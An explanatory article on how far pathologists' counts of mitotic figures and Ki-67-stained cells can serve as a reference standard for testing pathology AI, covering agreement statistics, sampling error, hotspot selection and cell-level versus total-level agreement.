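# How reliable human cell counts are as a reference for pathology AI

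## What pathologists count, and how agreement is measured

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue. For a suspected cancer, they examine a slice of the tumour a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, usually stained with haematoxylin and eosin, which turns nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. They judge what the tumour is and how aggressively it will probably behave from the appearance of its cells, partly by counting them. Many laboratories now scan their slides into digital images, on which artificial-intelligence (AI) models can also count cells. Researchers usually test such a model against the counts of a few readers, the people (mostly pathologists) who count or label cells by eye. How informative a good test result is therefore depends on the quality of the readers' counts.

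### Four kinds of count

The most important cell for grading a tumour is the mitotic figure, a cell in the middle of dividing. Pathologists recognise it by its dark, clumped chromosomes, the lack of a membrane around the nucleus and hair-like projections at the edge. Dying cells, shrivelled nuclei and flecks of stain can look much the same, and pathologists have to exclude them from the count.

Many mitotic figures suggest fast growth, so their number helps pathologists decide whether a tumour is malignant, how to grade it and what the patient can expect. *Counting mitoses* (Cree, Tan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the mitotic count, the number of figures in a set area, from the mitotic index, the percentage of tumour cells in division. The index accounts for how tightly the cells are packed, but pathologists rarely have time to count the hundreds of cells it needs. Routine practice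 therefore uses the count, now given per square millimetre or per 2 square millimetres. Older guidance used the microscope's "high-power field", whose area can differ almost sixfold between instruments.

Ki-67 is a protein present in proliferating cells, and an antibody stain makes it visible. The stain marks nuclei through the long phases in which a cell grows and copies its DNA, so far more cells stain for Ki-67 than show a mitotic figure. The Ki-67 index is the percentage of tumour cells that stain. Laboratories measure it in different ways, so one tumour could easily get different percentages. In *Digital Validation in Breast Cancer Needle Biopsies* (2024), pathologists counted nuclear staining of any strength as positive and averaged over the whole invasive tumour. The lung-tumour study *A Multimodal Biomarker Predicts Dissemination of Bronchial Carcinoid* (2022) used a visual estimate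 from the hotspot, the region where dividing cells seem densest. In *Automated quantification of Ki-67 proliferative index of excised neuroendocrine tumors* (2014), software counted the nuclei and calculated the percentage that stained.

Pathologists also estimate what share of the cells in a sample are tumour cells before genetic testing, because DNA from normal cells dilutes the signal of a mutation. They assess lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, that have moved into the tumour as a sign of how strongly the body has responded to it. In breast cancer they usually estimate by eye how much of the supporting tissue between the tumour cells the lymphocytes cover. Most of the detailed evidence on agreement concerns mitotic figures, because a reader can mark a dozen of them individually, while nobody marks thousands of cells one by one in routine work.

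### One slide, from region to grade

A pathologist looks over the whole section of a breast cancer at low magnification to find where to count dividing cells. *An international unified approach to reporting and grading invasive breast cancer* (Ellis, Rakha and colleagues, 2022) sets out the guidance of the International Collaboration on Cancer Reporting, an alliance of pathology organisations. Under this guidance, the pathologist counts at the edge of the tumour, where division is most active, and, if activity varies, in the area with the highest count. In *Defining the area of mitoses counting in invasive breast cancer* (2021), a study of 595 slides, a rise in tumour-cell density was the easiest sign of such a hotspot. Counting in less than 2 square millimetres in that study gave significantly lower counts, 3 square millimetres represented the tumour best, and counting in 4 or more took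 longer without adding much.

The pathologist then switches to high magnification and counts the definite mitotic figures in the chosen region, here 2 square millimetres. The total becomes a score from 1 to 3. Veta, van Diest and colleagues (2016), in *Mitosis Counting in Breast Cancer*, gave score 1 for 0 to 6 figures, score 2 for 7 to 12 and score 3 for more than 12. The pathologist also gives separate scores from 1 to 3 for how far the tumour cells still form glands and how abnormal their nuclei look, then adds the three scores. A sum of 3 to 5 means grade 1, 6 or 7 means grade 2, and 8 or 9 means grade 3.

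Suppose a tumour forms almost no glands (3) and has very abnormal nuclei (3). If the reader counts six mitotic figures, the mitotic score is 1, the sum is 7 and the grade is 2. If the reader counts seven, the mitotic score is 2, the sum is 8 and the grade is 3, so a single cell, perhaps one the reader was unsure about, can move the tumour into the highest grade.

Pathologists have rules for such cases. Cree and colleagues advise leaving out any cell the reader is uncertain about, which lowers counts. But Ellis and colleagues advise counting at least one more group of ten fields when a count is very close to a cut-off, and keeping the highest score, which raises counts.

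The cut-offs also vary. For an area of 2 square millimetres, Ellis and colleagues give 7 or fewer, 8 to 14, and 15 or more figures. Veta and colleagues used the Dutch cut-offs, which match the international guidance for a smaller area of ten microscope fields, about 1.7 square millimetres. A tumour with 7, 13 or 14 figures in 2 square millimetres therefore scores one point higher on the Dutch cut-offs than on the international ones, even if every reader agrees on every cell.

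### How a counting model works

A counting model processes a slide in steps. *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology* (Simmat, Guichard and colleagues, 2025) describes one for breast cancer. A neural network first finds the areas of invasive cancer at low magnification. A detector then searches those areas tile by tile and proposes locations that might contain a mitotic figure. A classifier examines a small crop around each proposal and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. The program discards every proposal below a fixed threshold and counts the rest. To find hotspots, it counts the remaining figures in a circle of 1 square millimetre, adds a fraction of those in the surrounding ring out to 2 square millimetres, and ranks the circles. Designs vary widely, and *Recent Advances in Automated Mitosis Detection in Digital Pathology* (Albahri, Kukuk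 and colleagues, 2026) sorts 60 method papers into seven families. But 53 of the 60 methods detect individual figures, so researchers can compare the model's marks with readers' marks cell by cell.

The model's count depends heavily on its confidence threshold. A low threshold includes look-alikes, and a high one excludes real mitotic figures. Veta and colleagues kept locations with a confidence above 0.85, which they chose because it gave the best match to labels two readers had agreed on in 11 tumours outside the training set. Readers' labels had therefore shaped the model's counts through both training and the choice of threshold before any test against new readers. A confidence of 0.85 also cannot be assumed to mean that 85 per cent of such cells are dividing unless someone has checked.

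### Measures for individual cells

Two readers study the same region. One marks 12 cells as mitotic figures and the other marks 14, and 10 of the cells are the same. Their totals are close, so their count-level agreement is good. Cell-level agreement depends on whether they marked the same cells, and measuring it requires a rule for when two marks refer to one cell. Veta and colleagues counted two marks as the same cell if they were less than 7.5 micrometres apart, about the average size of a mitotic figure in their images.

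Now treat the first reader's 12 marks as the reference. Precision is the share of the second reader's marks that are in the reference, 10 out of 14, or 0.71. Recall is the share of reference cells that the second reader marked, 10 out of 12, or 0.83. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, and for two sets of marks it reduces to a simple fraction:

F1 = 2 × shared cells / (cells in set A + cells in set B) = 20 / 26 = 0.77

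In image analysis papers, F1 is often called the Dice coefficient. If the readers had agreed on only 6 cells, F1 would have been 12/26, or 0.46, but their totals would still have been 12 and 14. Comparing totals can therefore make agreement look equally good in both cases.

Swapping the two readers exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so researchers can compute it without deciding which reader is right. F1 deliberately excludes cells that neither reader marked, because in a region with thousands of nuclei and a dozen mitotic figures, a reader who marked nothing would be right about more than 99 per cent of the cells. F1 also depends on how researchers combine tumours. Pooling all marks into one calculation gives most weight to tumours with many figures, while averaging over tumours gives a tumour with two figures the same weight as one with eighty.

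In the system of Simmat and colleagues, adding a classifier to filter the detector's proposals raised precision but lowered recall. On test slides where experts had labelled 153 mitotic figures, the detector alone made about 680 proposals, which included 86 of the labelled figures, for a recall of 56.2 per cent and a precision of 12.6 per cent. After filtering, about 240 proposals remained, 67 of them correct, for a recall of 43.8 per cent and a precision of 27.6 per cent. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.34. The filter removed more than 400 false alarms but also 19 labelled figures. Some of the roughly 175 remaining false alarms may be mitotic figures that the experts missed, and precision does not distinguish those from the model's own mistakes.

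### Measures for scores and totals

When readers assign categories, such as a mitotic score of 1, 2 or 3, the usual measure is kappa. It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a table from Veta and colleagues, two of the readers scored 100 tumours and gave the same score to 87. The first reader gave score 1 to 62 tumours and the second to 63, so readers assigning scores at random at those rates would often have agreed. Across all three scores, chance agreement is 47 per cent, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 0.76.

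This plain version counts a disagreement between scores 1 and 2 the same as one between 1 and 3. Weighted versions count the larger gap more heavily. With linear weights, a two-point gap counts twice as much as a one-point gap, and kappa for the same table is 0.84. With quadratic weights, it counts four times as much, and kappa is 0.89, the figure Veta and colleagues report. Simmat and colleagues use linear weights, so the kappas from the two studies are not directly comparable.

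For totals and percentages, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of all variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a simple model of a single measurement. Applied to cell counts, it makes the count that a reader gives a tumour the sum of the average over all tumours, the amount by which this tumour really differs from that average, and an error. The ICC compares the variances of the last two terms:

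ICC = σ²(tumours) / (σ²(tumours) + σ²(error))

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, illustrate the ICC with invented measurements of how far six people's spines bend. The true variance is 9.6 and the error variance 12.8, so the ICC, which is the true variance divided by the total, is 9.6/22.4, or 0.43. They call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent, and recommend applying these labels to the whole confidence interval, not just the estimate. Liljequist and colleagues are less keen on fixed bands and think that whether a value is good enough should depend on what the measurement is for. The ICC can also be low when the cases are much alike, because the true variance is then small however careful the readers are.

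There are several forms of ICC. If one reader always counts three more figures than another, a "consistency" ICC leaves out that difference and the two readers look perfectly reliable, while an "absolute agreement" ICC includes it as unwanted variation and is lower. Absolute agreement is the relevant form for a score with fixed cut-offs, because three extra figures can change the grade. The ICC for the average of several readers is generally higher than the ICC for one reader, so it is a poor guide to reliability in a clinic where one pathologist counts alone.

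Limits of agreement express the disagreement between two readers as a number of cells. To calculate them, one takes the difference between the readers' counts for each tumour, then the mean and standard deviation of these differences. The limits lie 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, and about 95 per cent of the differences fall between them if the differences are normally distributed. A mean difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 would give limits of roughly −5 and +7. Score 2 covers only six values, so two such readers would often give the same tumour different scores.

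Most tumours have few mitotic figures and a small number have very many, so Veta and colleagues compared the logarithms of the counts. A difference between logarithms corresponds to a ratio between counts. The largest mean difference between two readers was 0.14, a ratio of about 1.4. They judged this small compared with the spread of counts between tumours, which is reasonable for ranking tumours but less so for classifying a tumour near a cut-off.

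*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (2026), the protocol for a review of methods, defines reliability as the ability of a measurement to tell cases apart, and agreement as the degree to which scores are identical. By these definitions, the ICC measures reliability and the limits of agreement measure agreement, though many papers use the two terms interchangeably.

### Agreeing and being right

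In the broader sense, reliability means that readers agree with one another, and accuracy means that they are right. High reliability does not guarantee accuracy. If readers agree perfectly but all mistake a certain kind of dying cell for a mitotic figure, F1, kappa, the ICC and the limits of agreement will all be excellent despite the error. A shared error does not lower the ICC because the model behind it defines a tumour's "true" value as the average that a very large number of readings would approach, and that average includes the error.

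Published "accuracy" figures often measure agreement between pathologists. Simmat and colleagues defined accuracy as the share of slides on which a pathologist's mitotic score matched the consensus of a reference panel of three experts. One junior pathologist's accuracy rose from 62 per cent without the model to 76 per cent with it. But the experts had disagreed on 17 of the 50 slides before they met to agree on scores. The 76 per cent measures agreement with the panel, and how often the panel was right about the tumours is unknown.

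This is why Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) replaced "ground truth" with "reference standard" in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, a list of what researchers should report about such models. "Ground truth" comes from meteorology, where it meant an observation made on the ground rather than by remote sensing. In medicine it suggests that somebody knows the correct answer, when the label may be uncertain. A reference standard is the benchmark against which researchers measure a model, whether or not it is correct. Tejani and colleagues advise against "gold standard" for similar reasons.

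The better term does not improve the labels. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of AI for finding inflammation at the roots of teeth, notes that CLAIM and similar checklists require researchers to describe how they made their reference, who labelled the images and how much the labels varied. None of the checklists requires a label independent of the image under test. A dental study could therefore satisfy every item with labels that readers drew from the same X-rays the model saw, even though one such label had a sensitivity of only 0.27 against microscopic examination of the tissue. Readers who label mitotic figures usually do examine the tissue, through a microscope or on a scan of the slide, but their labels still come from the same stained cells that the model has to judge.

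## Why two counts of the same tumour differ

Suppose two pathologists count the mitotic figures in 2 square millimetres of the same breast cancer, and one gets 6 and the other 13. Chance may explain part of the gap, because a small patch of tissue rarely holds exactly the average number of dividing cells. One pathologist may also have picked a more active part of the tumour, and the two may have disagreed about which cells were dividing. Counting a larger area reduces the effect of chance, help in finding the most active area makes pathologists more likely to count in the same place, and clearer criteria or a better stain make individual cells easier to judge.

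### Chance

Even a reader who never misjudges a cell gets different counts from one patch to the next. Student (1907), in *On the Error of Counting with a Haemacytometer*, calculated how much such counts vary. "Student" was the pen name of William Sealy Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery and was counting yeast. A haemocytometer is a ruled glass slide that holds a thin layer of liquid of known depth, so a person can count the cells on some of the squares and estimate how many the liquid contains.

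Student imagined a well-mixed liquid spread over N squares, with m cells per square on average. There are then mN cells, and each has a chance of 1/N of settling on any particular square. The number of cells on that square follows a binomial distribution, and when N is very large the probability of finding exactly r cells becomes

P(r) = e^(−m) × m^r / r!

This is the Poisson distribution, although *Statistical control in haematology* notes that Student did not use the name or know of the earlier work. Its variance equals its mean, so a count that averages m has a standard deviation of √m. The standard deviation is about 3 for an average of 10, and 10 for an average of 100.

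To test the formula, he killed yeast cells, set them in gelatine and counted those in all 400 squares at each of four concentrations. At the highest concentration, with 4.68 cells per square, the formula predicted 74 squares with four cells and 70 with five, and he found 86 and 70. The formula fitted one of the other three concentrations poorly, but he thought it was close enough to use.

Suppose a tumour averages 10 mitotic figures per 2 square millimetres, scattered at random. On the Dutch cut-offs, 7 to 12 figures give a mitotic score of 2. A perfect counter would find 6 or fewer about 13 per cent of the time and more than 12 about 21 per cent of the time, so a third of perfect counts would give the wrong score. On the international cut-offs, where 8 to 14 figures give a score of 2, 30 per cent would be wrong. Two perfect counters who each chose a separate patch would give this tumour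 different Dutch scores half the time, and the limits of agreement between them would be roughly −9 and +9 figures.

Student also showed that accuracy depends on how many cells a person counts, whatever the dilution or the size of the squares. If the mean count is m, the standard deviation is √m, which is 32 per cent of a mean of 10 and 16 per cent of a mean of 40. Halving the relative error therefore takes four times as many cells, which in a tumour with few mitotic figures means examining four times the area.

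Bonert and Tate (2017), in *Mitotic counts in breast cancer should be standardized*, simulated a million breast cancers to see how often chance alone would change the score. They gave each tumour a true density of mitotic figures, sampled its cells at random and compared the score with the true one. Ten of the smallest microscope fields in the American guidance cover 1.26 square millimetres, and 16 per cent of tumours got the wrong score at that size. Ten of the largest fields cover 3.74 square millimetres, which reduced the error rate to 9 per cent. Tumours with a true score of 2 were scored wrongly most often because they have a cut-off on either side. Of these, 55 per cent got the right score at the smaller size and 82 per cent at the larger. When the area was increased to 20 square millimetres, 4 per cent of tumours still got the wrong score.

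Bonert and Tate's simulation took its mix of tumours from *Mitotic index of invasive breast carcinoma* (2009), for which Meyer, Cosatto and Graf counted two to six separate sets of ten fields in each of 328 real cancers. Bonert and Tate report that their error rates match the ones found in that study. They propose counting a small standard area first and continuing only if the result is close to a cut-off. They also point out that many pathologists start counting only once they have found a mitotic figure. This habit raises counts, and their simulation left it out.

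For a Ki-67 index, the reader decides in advance how many cells to examine, and the standard error of the percentage is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the true proportion of stained cells and n the number of cells counted. If the true index is 20 per cent, the 95 per cent margin is about 8 percentage points either way with 100 cells, 3.5 points with 500 and under 2 points with 2,000. A reader who counts 100 cells could easily report 13 or 27 per cent for this tumour without making a single mistake.

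All these calculations assume that dividing cells lie at random, and in many tumours they cluster. Student warned that the real error is always larger when cells come in clumps of varying size. He had checked his yeast for this by comparing squares with their four nearest neighbours, and found almost no correlation. Neighbouring patches of a tumour are often alike, because an active area can be much larger than the patch a reader counts. If the local average varies from place to place, that variation adds to the error:

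variance of a count = m + variance of the local average

If half the patches in a tumour average 5 figures and the other half 15, the overall average is still 10, but the variance is 10 + 25 = 35 and the standard deviation almost 6. A perfect counter who picked a patch at random would count 6 or fewer figures 38 per cent of the time and more than 12 figures 37 per cent of the time, so the tumour would get its "true" score of 2 only a quarter of the time.

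### The choice of area

Pathologists look for the hotspot, but it is hard to find because mitotic figures are visible only at high magnification, where a pathologist sees only a tiny part of the slide. If they always found the same hotspot, clustering would cause little disagreement between their counts.

Guidance tells readers to look at the edge of the tumour. *Defining the area of mitoses counting in invasive breast cancer* mapped the hotspots on 113 whole slides, using 56,169 mitotic figures marked by two readers. The hotspots were at the edge in 34 per cent of tumours, in the centre in 8 per cent and spread over the whole tumour in 48 per cent, while the remaining 10 per cent had no hotspot. When two pathologists each circled a hotspot on the same 40 slides, they agreed only moderately (kappa 0.53). Kappa rose to 0.75 once they applied written criteria, chiefly to look for dense cells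 and solid growth. The count also depended on the shape of the area. For the same 3 square millimetres, the median count was 14 when readers moved through separate screens and 9 when they stayed inside one rectangle.

Simmat and colleagues let two junior pathologists choose where to count on 50 breast cancer slides. Their counting areas overlapped, even partly, on only 44 per cent of the slides. When a model suggested hotspots, which the pathologists could ignore, the share with any overlap rose to 60 per cent.

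The most direct measurements come from mast cell tumours, a skin cancer of dogs. Aubreville, Bertram and colleagues (*Deep learning algorithms out-perform veterinary pathologists*, 2020; preprint 2019) used 32 slides on which two pathologists had agreed on every mitotic figure in the whole tumour, 44,880 in all. Eight other readers, five board-certified veterinary pathologists and three in training, each placed a rectangle of 2.37 square millimetres where they would normally count. The researchers then looked up how many of the marked figures lay in each rectangle, so any difference between readers came only from placement.

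Under the grading scheme for these tumours, 7 or more mitotic figures in such an area mean a high grade. For tumours clearly above or below this threshold, the choice of area did not change the grade. But in six borderline tumours, at least one reader chose an area with fewer than 7 figures although another part of the slide had more. Kappa for the borderline tumours was 0.82 among the board-certified pathologists and 0.71 among the trainees, and a separate test on the counts found no significant difference between the two groups of readers. In one tumour, all eight readers missed the area with the most figures, and the best area any of them chose held at most half as many as one that a model had found. In the three tumours Aubreville and colleagues examined most closely, the readers had followed the advice to choose areas crowded with cells, but the mitotic figures were not evenly spread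 within the crowded tissue.

The researchers also trained three kinds of neural network on some of the slides and used them to rank the possible rectangles on the rest. In every tumour, the models' areas held more figures on average than the readers' areas. The best model, a detector followed by a classifier, found the area with the highest count of all in 16 of the 32 tumours, and a reader beat it in only five. It had some advantages, because the same two-pathologist labels trained the model and defined the right answer, and all the slides came from one archive and one scanner. Still, when a reader picks an area with half the available figures, small errors in the labels are unlikely to explain the gap.

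Bertram, Aubreville and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted mitotic count using a deep learning–based algorithm improves interobserver reproducibility*, went on to measure how this affects counts. Twenty-three pathologists counted mitotic figures in 50 canine mast cell tumours, first in areas they chose themselves. At least three days later, they counted again in a fixed rectangle where a model had found the most figures, without seeing the model's marks. In a third round, they also saw the marks.

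| | Own area | Fixed area | Fixed area with model's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean count | 33.5 | 51.9 | 59.6 |
| ICC | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Coefficient of variation | 78% | 51% | 35% |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation between readers divided by their mean. When the area is fixed, every reader looks at the same cells, which removes differences due to chance as well as those due to the choice of area. If the errors are independent, the fall from 78 to 51 per cent means that these two sources made up a little over half of the variance in the unaided counts. This estimate is rough because the fixed areas also held more figures and the pathologists always did the unaided round first. The confidence intervals of the first two ICCs also overlap.

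The effect on classification was large for tumours near a cut-off. Bertram and colleagues set the line between low and high risk at 5 mitotic figures. As the correct count, they used one pathologist's count in the fixed area, made with the help of a PHH3 stain. In seven tumours with a correct count of 5 to 9, readers reached 5 only 32 per cent of the time when they chose their own area, compared with 70 per cent in the fixed area. But the researchers had already excluded seven of 70 candidate tumours because the model had placed its rectangle outside the tumour, for example over hair follicles, so the study overstates how well the model finds the right place.

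The densest area may also not be the best one to count. If a tumour is evenly active and averages 10 mitotic figures per patch, a reader will find more than 12 figures 21 per cent of the time by counting one patch, and 37 per cent of the time by counting two and keeping the higher total. A program that compares every possible rectangle inflates the count much more, and will report a "hotspot" even where the differences are due to chance. Aubreville and colleagues note that researchers derived the existing cut-offs from hand-picked areas, which probably missed the densest tissue, so counts from a program may need higher cut-offs. Counting a larger area would reduce chance error, but would also bring the count closer to the slide's average.

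The best area to count is the one that best predicts the patient's outcome, and Aubreville and colleagues knew of no proof that hotspots do this better than average mitotic counts. *Intratumoral distribution of anisokaryosis in canine cutaneous mast cell tumors* (Bertram, Wilm and colleagues, 2026) compared areas using a different feature, variation in the size of nuclei. The area under the curve for predicting death from the tumour, where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect, was 0.862 for randomly chosen areas, 0.901 for areas that pathologists picked and 0.956 for areas at the 90th percentile of the slide. So the pathologists' choices were informative but could have been better, at least for nuclear size.

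### Deciding which cells to count

In the study by Bertram and colleagues, 23 pathologists counted mitotic figures in the same area of each of 50 tumours, without seeing the model's marks. Their totals over the 50 tumours ranged from 1,263 to 4,412. Neither chance nor the choice of area can explain that gap. Some pathologists overlooked more mitotic figures than others, and they differed in which cells they classed as mitotic figures and which as look-alikes.

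Pathologists' counts agree more closely when a stain makes dividing cells easier to see. In *Assessment of tumour proliferation by use of the mitotic activity index*, three pathologists had an intraclass correlation of 0.86 when they counted cells stained for PHH3 and 0.57 when they counted mitotic figures on the routine stain.

Disagreement between counts can't always be traced to one source. In *How Reliable Is Ki-67 Immunohistochemistry in Grade 2 Breast Carcinomas?*, 15 Swiss pathologists assessed three tumours of intermediate grade. They worked in areas they chose and in areas marked for them, by counting and by eye, and on slides from one central laboratory and slides they had stained themselves. Kappa was 0.04 to 0.14, and none of these factors could explain the disagreement by itself. Three tumours are very few, and tumours of the same grade are hard to tell apart, so the low values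 are weak evidence of how much pathologists usually disagree. They do suggest that giving everyone the same area, or the same stain, won't necessarily produce agreement.

The same reader can also get different counts from the same tumour. In *Evaluation of Ki67 Expression across Distinct Categories of Breast Cancer Specimens*, one reader recounted Ki-67 in 50 cases after six months, and the kappa between the two counts was 0.88. Kappa with a second reader on whole sections was 0.71. In *Histological grading of breast cancer on needle core biopsy*, the 95 per cent limits of agreement between repeated Ki-67 readings by the same observer were −8.4 and +12.6 percentage points. The paper calls this reproducibility adequate, but the limits are wide enough to move many tumours across a cut-off. The limits for PHH3 counts were −40.5 and +56.5 figures, but these are hard to interpret without knowing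 how high the counts were, because differences usually grow with the count.

If a reader has to choose the area again for a second count, every source of error can affect the result. If the area is fixed, the two counts can differ only because the reader's judgement or attention has changed.

### Other sections, stains and screens

Two pathologists may grade different samples of the same tumour. One may have a needle biopsy, a thin core taken before surgery, and the other the tumour that the surgeon removed. *Histological grading of breast cancer on needle core biopsy* compared the two for 101 cancers. The mitotic scores agreed in just under two thirds, with a kappa of 0.25. The surgical sample had the higher score in 35 tumours and the biopsy in one, and 15 tumours went from score 1 on the biopsy to score 3 on the surgical sample. Chance alone would have produced a more even split. A core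 that misses the hotspot would give a lower score, although differences in how the laboratory preserved the tissue could also contribute to the gap.

The choice of stain also changes the count. *Ki-67 proliferation index but not mitotic thresholds integrates the molecular prognostic stratification*, a study of lower-grade brain tumours, reports a median of 1 mitotic figure per ten fields with the routine stain and 2 with PHH3. When the two stains are on separate slices, some of the difference arises because the slices contain different cells. Bertram and colleagues avoided this by washing out the routine stain and restaining the same slice for PHH3.

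Reading on a screen tends to lower the count. In *Evaluation of Mitotic Activity Index in Breast Cancer*, three readers each counted mitotic figures in 100 tumours, both through a microscope and on scanned slides. The scanned count was lower in 156 of the 300 comparisons, higher in 99 and the same in 45. The ICC between a reader's own two counts ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. A reader cannot focus up and down on an ordinary scan, which makes some figures harder to recognise. A reference standard made on scans may therefore include fewer mitotic figures than the same readers would find with a microscope.

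### Studies that fix the area in advance

Many studies of agreement give every reader the same preselected area. This is a sensible way to test how well readers identify cells, but it removes the differences caused by chance and by the choice of area, so it understates how much two pathologists would disagree in routine work.

In *Ki-67 Proliferation Index in Pulmonary Neuroendocrine Neoplasms*, Teoman, Turkmen Usta and colleagues (2026) had four pathologists each count about 2,000 cells in one preselected hotspot per tumour, and found almost perfect agreement (ICC 0.998). They note that this reflects agreement on counting and classifying cells within the same region and leaves out the choice of hotspot. The result therefore doesn't show that four pathologists working separately, each choosing their own hotspot, would report nearly the same index.

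When pathologists have to find their own area, agreement is usually much lower. The two junior pathologists in the study by Simmat and colleagues reached a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the mitotic score, which rose to 0.67 when a model suggested hotspots and marked mitotic figures. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a review, describes a similar gain in breast cancer, from 0.689 on glass slides to 0.814 on scanned slides with a model-selected hotspot, though that comparison changed both the medium and the area.

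Test sets for AI models often have the same limitation. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (2026), which reports on a 2025 competition for mitosis-detection models, criticises earlier test sets for using only hotspots that experts had picked, partly to avoid tissue full of mitosis look-alikes. A good result on such a set shows that a model marks much the same cells as the readers in areas they chose. It doesn't show whether the model could find those areas itself or count correctly in the rest of the slide.

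## Agreement on the total and agreement on individual cells

Suppose two readers count the mitotic figures in the same 2 square millimetres of a breast cancer. Each counts ten, so both give the tumour a mitotic score of 2. But if they marked none of the same cells, their F1 score is 0.

If two readers each mark ten cells as mitotic figures but have none in common, their equal totals show only that they would report the same number. The region might hold 20 real mitotic figures, of which each reader found half. It might hold ten, if one reader is right about every cell and the other is wrong about every cell. It might hold none, if both readers marked only look-alikes. The correct mitotic scores for these three cases would be 3, 2 and 1.

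Real readers do better than this, but for a long time nobody could measure how much better. A person at a microscope has no precise way to record the position of a cell a hundredth of a millimetre across, so researchers compared only totals and scores. Scanned slides made it possible to record each cell's position, and Veta and colleagues were the first to report agreement on individual mitotic figures.

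### Three readers and 84 tumours

The researchers used 100 consecutive breast cancers from two Dutch laboratories, 94 of them surgical samples and six needle biopsies, with one region of 2 square millimetres chosen in advance on each slide. Three pathologists with long experience of counting mitotic figures independently marked them in these regions on a screen, following a strict protocol. For 84 tumours, the researchers had the positions of all three pathologists' marks. They also ran a model on the same slides.

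| Pair | Cells each marked | Cells both marked | F1 | Kappa for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers 1 and 2 | 783 and 698 | 496 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 783 and 774 | 446 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 698 and 774 | 433 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Reader 1 and model | 783 and 640 | 369 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Reader 2 and model | 698 and 640 | 377 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Reader 3 and model | 774 and 640 | 353 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

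The cell counts and F1 scores cover the 84 tumours, and the kappas cover all 100.

The three readers look almost interchangeable by kappa, but the highest F1 for any pair on individual cells was 0.67. Readers 1 and 2 had that F1 even though their totals were the furthest apart, at 85 cells, while Readers 1 and 3 had the lowest F1 and the closest totals, nine cells apart. Three pairs are too few to establish an inverse relationship, but they show that close totals don't reliably indicate how many cells two readers share.

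Readers 1 and 3 also differed in ways that matter to patients, despite their near-identical totals. They gave different scores to 25 of the 100 tumours. Reader 3 gave the higher score in 17 of these and reader 1 in eight, so much of the difference cancelled out when the researchers added up the counts.

In a sample of 192 cells, those that only one reader had marked averaged 8.7 micrometres at their longest, compared with 9.8 for those that all three had marked. Smaller cells are easier to overlook, and the hair-like projections that identify them are harder to see. Veta and colleagues suggest adding a size limit to the counting rules. That might help, but the difference is only about a micrometre, so a limit would probably also exclude some cells that all three readers marked.

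The model did somewhat worse than the readers. Its best F1 with a reader (0.56) was about the same as the lowest between two readers (0.57). More worryingly, it differed from a reader by two score levels, 1 against 3, in 13 of 300 comparisons, while the readers differed from one another by that much in 2 of 300. It was trained on only 458 mitotic figures from eight tumours, and its input at each location was a window less than 16 micrometres wide. In some tumours it marked dark objects in damaged tissue that a pathologist would have recognised from their surroundings as artefacts.

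Models have improved a lot since then. *Robust Pan-Cancer Mitotic Figure Detection with YOLOv12* (Bourgade, Balezo and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.80 on hotspots and 0.72 on more varied regions. These scores are not directly comparable with the overlap between two individual readers, because the reference was the set of labels that two readers and a tie-breaker had settled for the competition described in *Mitosis Detection in the Wild*.

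### Why the totals agree

Reader 1 marked 337 cells that reader 3 did not, and reader 3 marked 328 that reader 1 did not. Both readers marked another 446. They disagreed about 665 cells, but their totals differed by only 9 (337 − 328) because the disagreements nearly cancelled out.

Two experts who learned the same criteria can be expected to agree more closely on the total than on individual cells, because they tend to accept a similar share of the doubtful cells but not the same ones. Suppose a tumour has 6 obvious mitotic figures and 12 doubtful cells, and each reader accepts all the obvious figures and a random third of the doubtful cells. Each reader counts 10 on average. Both accept the 6 obvious figures and, on average, 1.3 of the doubtful cells, which gives an F1 of about 0.73.

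A reader's total can match the truth in the same way, when the number of figures missed equals the number of look-alikes wrongly marked. In machine learning, estimating how many items belong to a class, without necessarily classifying each one correctly, is called quantification. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 1,500 items, 1,000 of which belong to the class. A hypothetical classifier misses 170 of the 1,000 and wrongly includes 170 of the other 500, so its total is exactly 1,000 despite 340 errors.

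### When the errors stop cancelling

The expected count for a region depends on four quantities:

expected count = (1 − m) × T + f × L

Here T is the number of real mitotic figures, L the number of look-alikes, m the share of real figures that the reader misses and f the share of look-alikes that the reader accepts. The count is right only if m × T equals f × L. A reader's habits determine m and f, but the tumour determines T and L. Suppose a reader misses 20 per cent of real figures and accepts 10 per cent of look-alikes:

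| Real figures | Look-alikes | Missed | Wrongly marked | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 70 | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| 5 | 60 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 34 |

The reader's count is exactly right for the tumour with 10 figures and 20 look-alikes. With 70 look-alikes, the same habits raise the score from 2 to 3, and in the tumour with 5 figures they raise it from 1 to 2. In the tumour with 40 figures, the reader counts six too few, but the score doesn't change.

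dos Reis and colleagues prove the general version. If a classifier's error rates stay fixed, its total is right at one proportion of the class, and the error grows in a straight line on either side. It overcounts when the class is rarer and undercounts when the class is more common. If their imaginary classifier had to count 500 items among 1,500 instead of 1,000, it would report 755.

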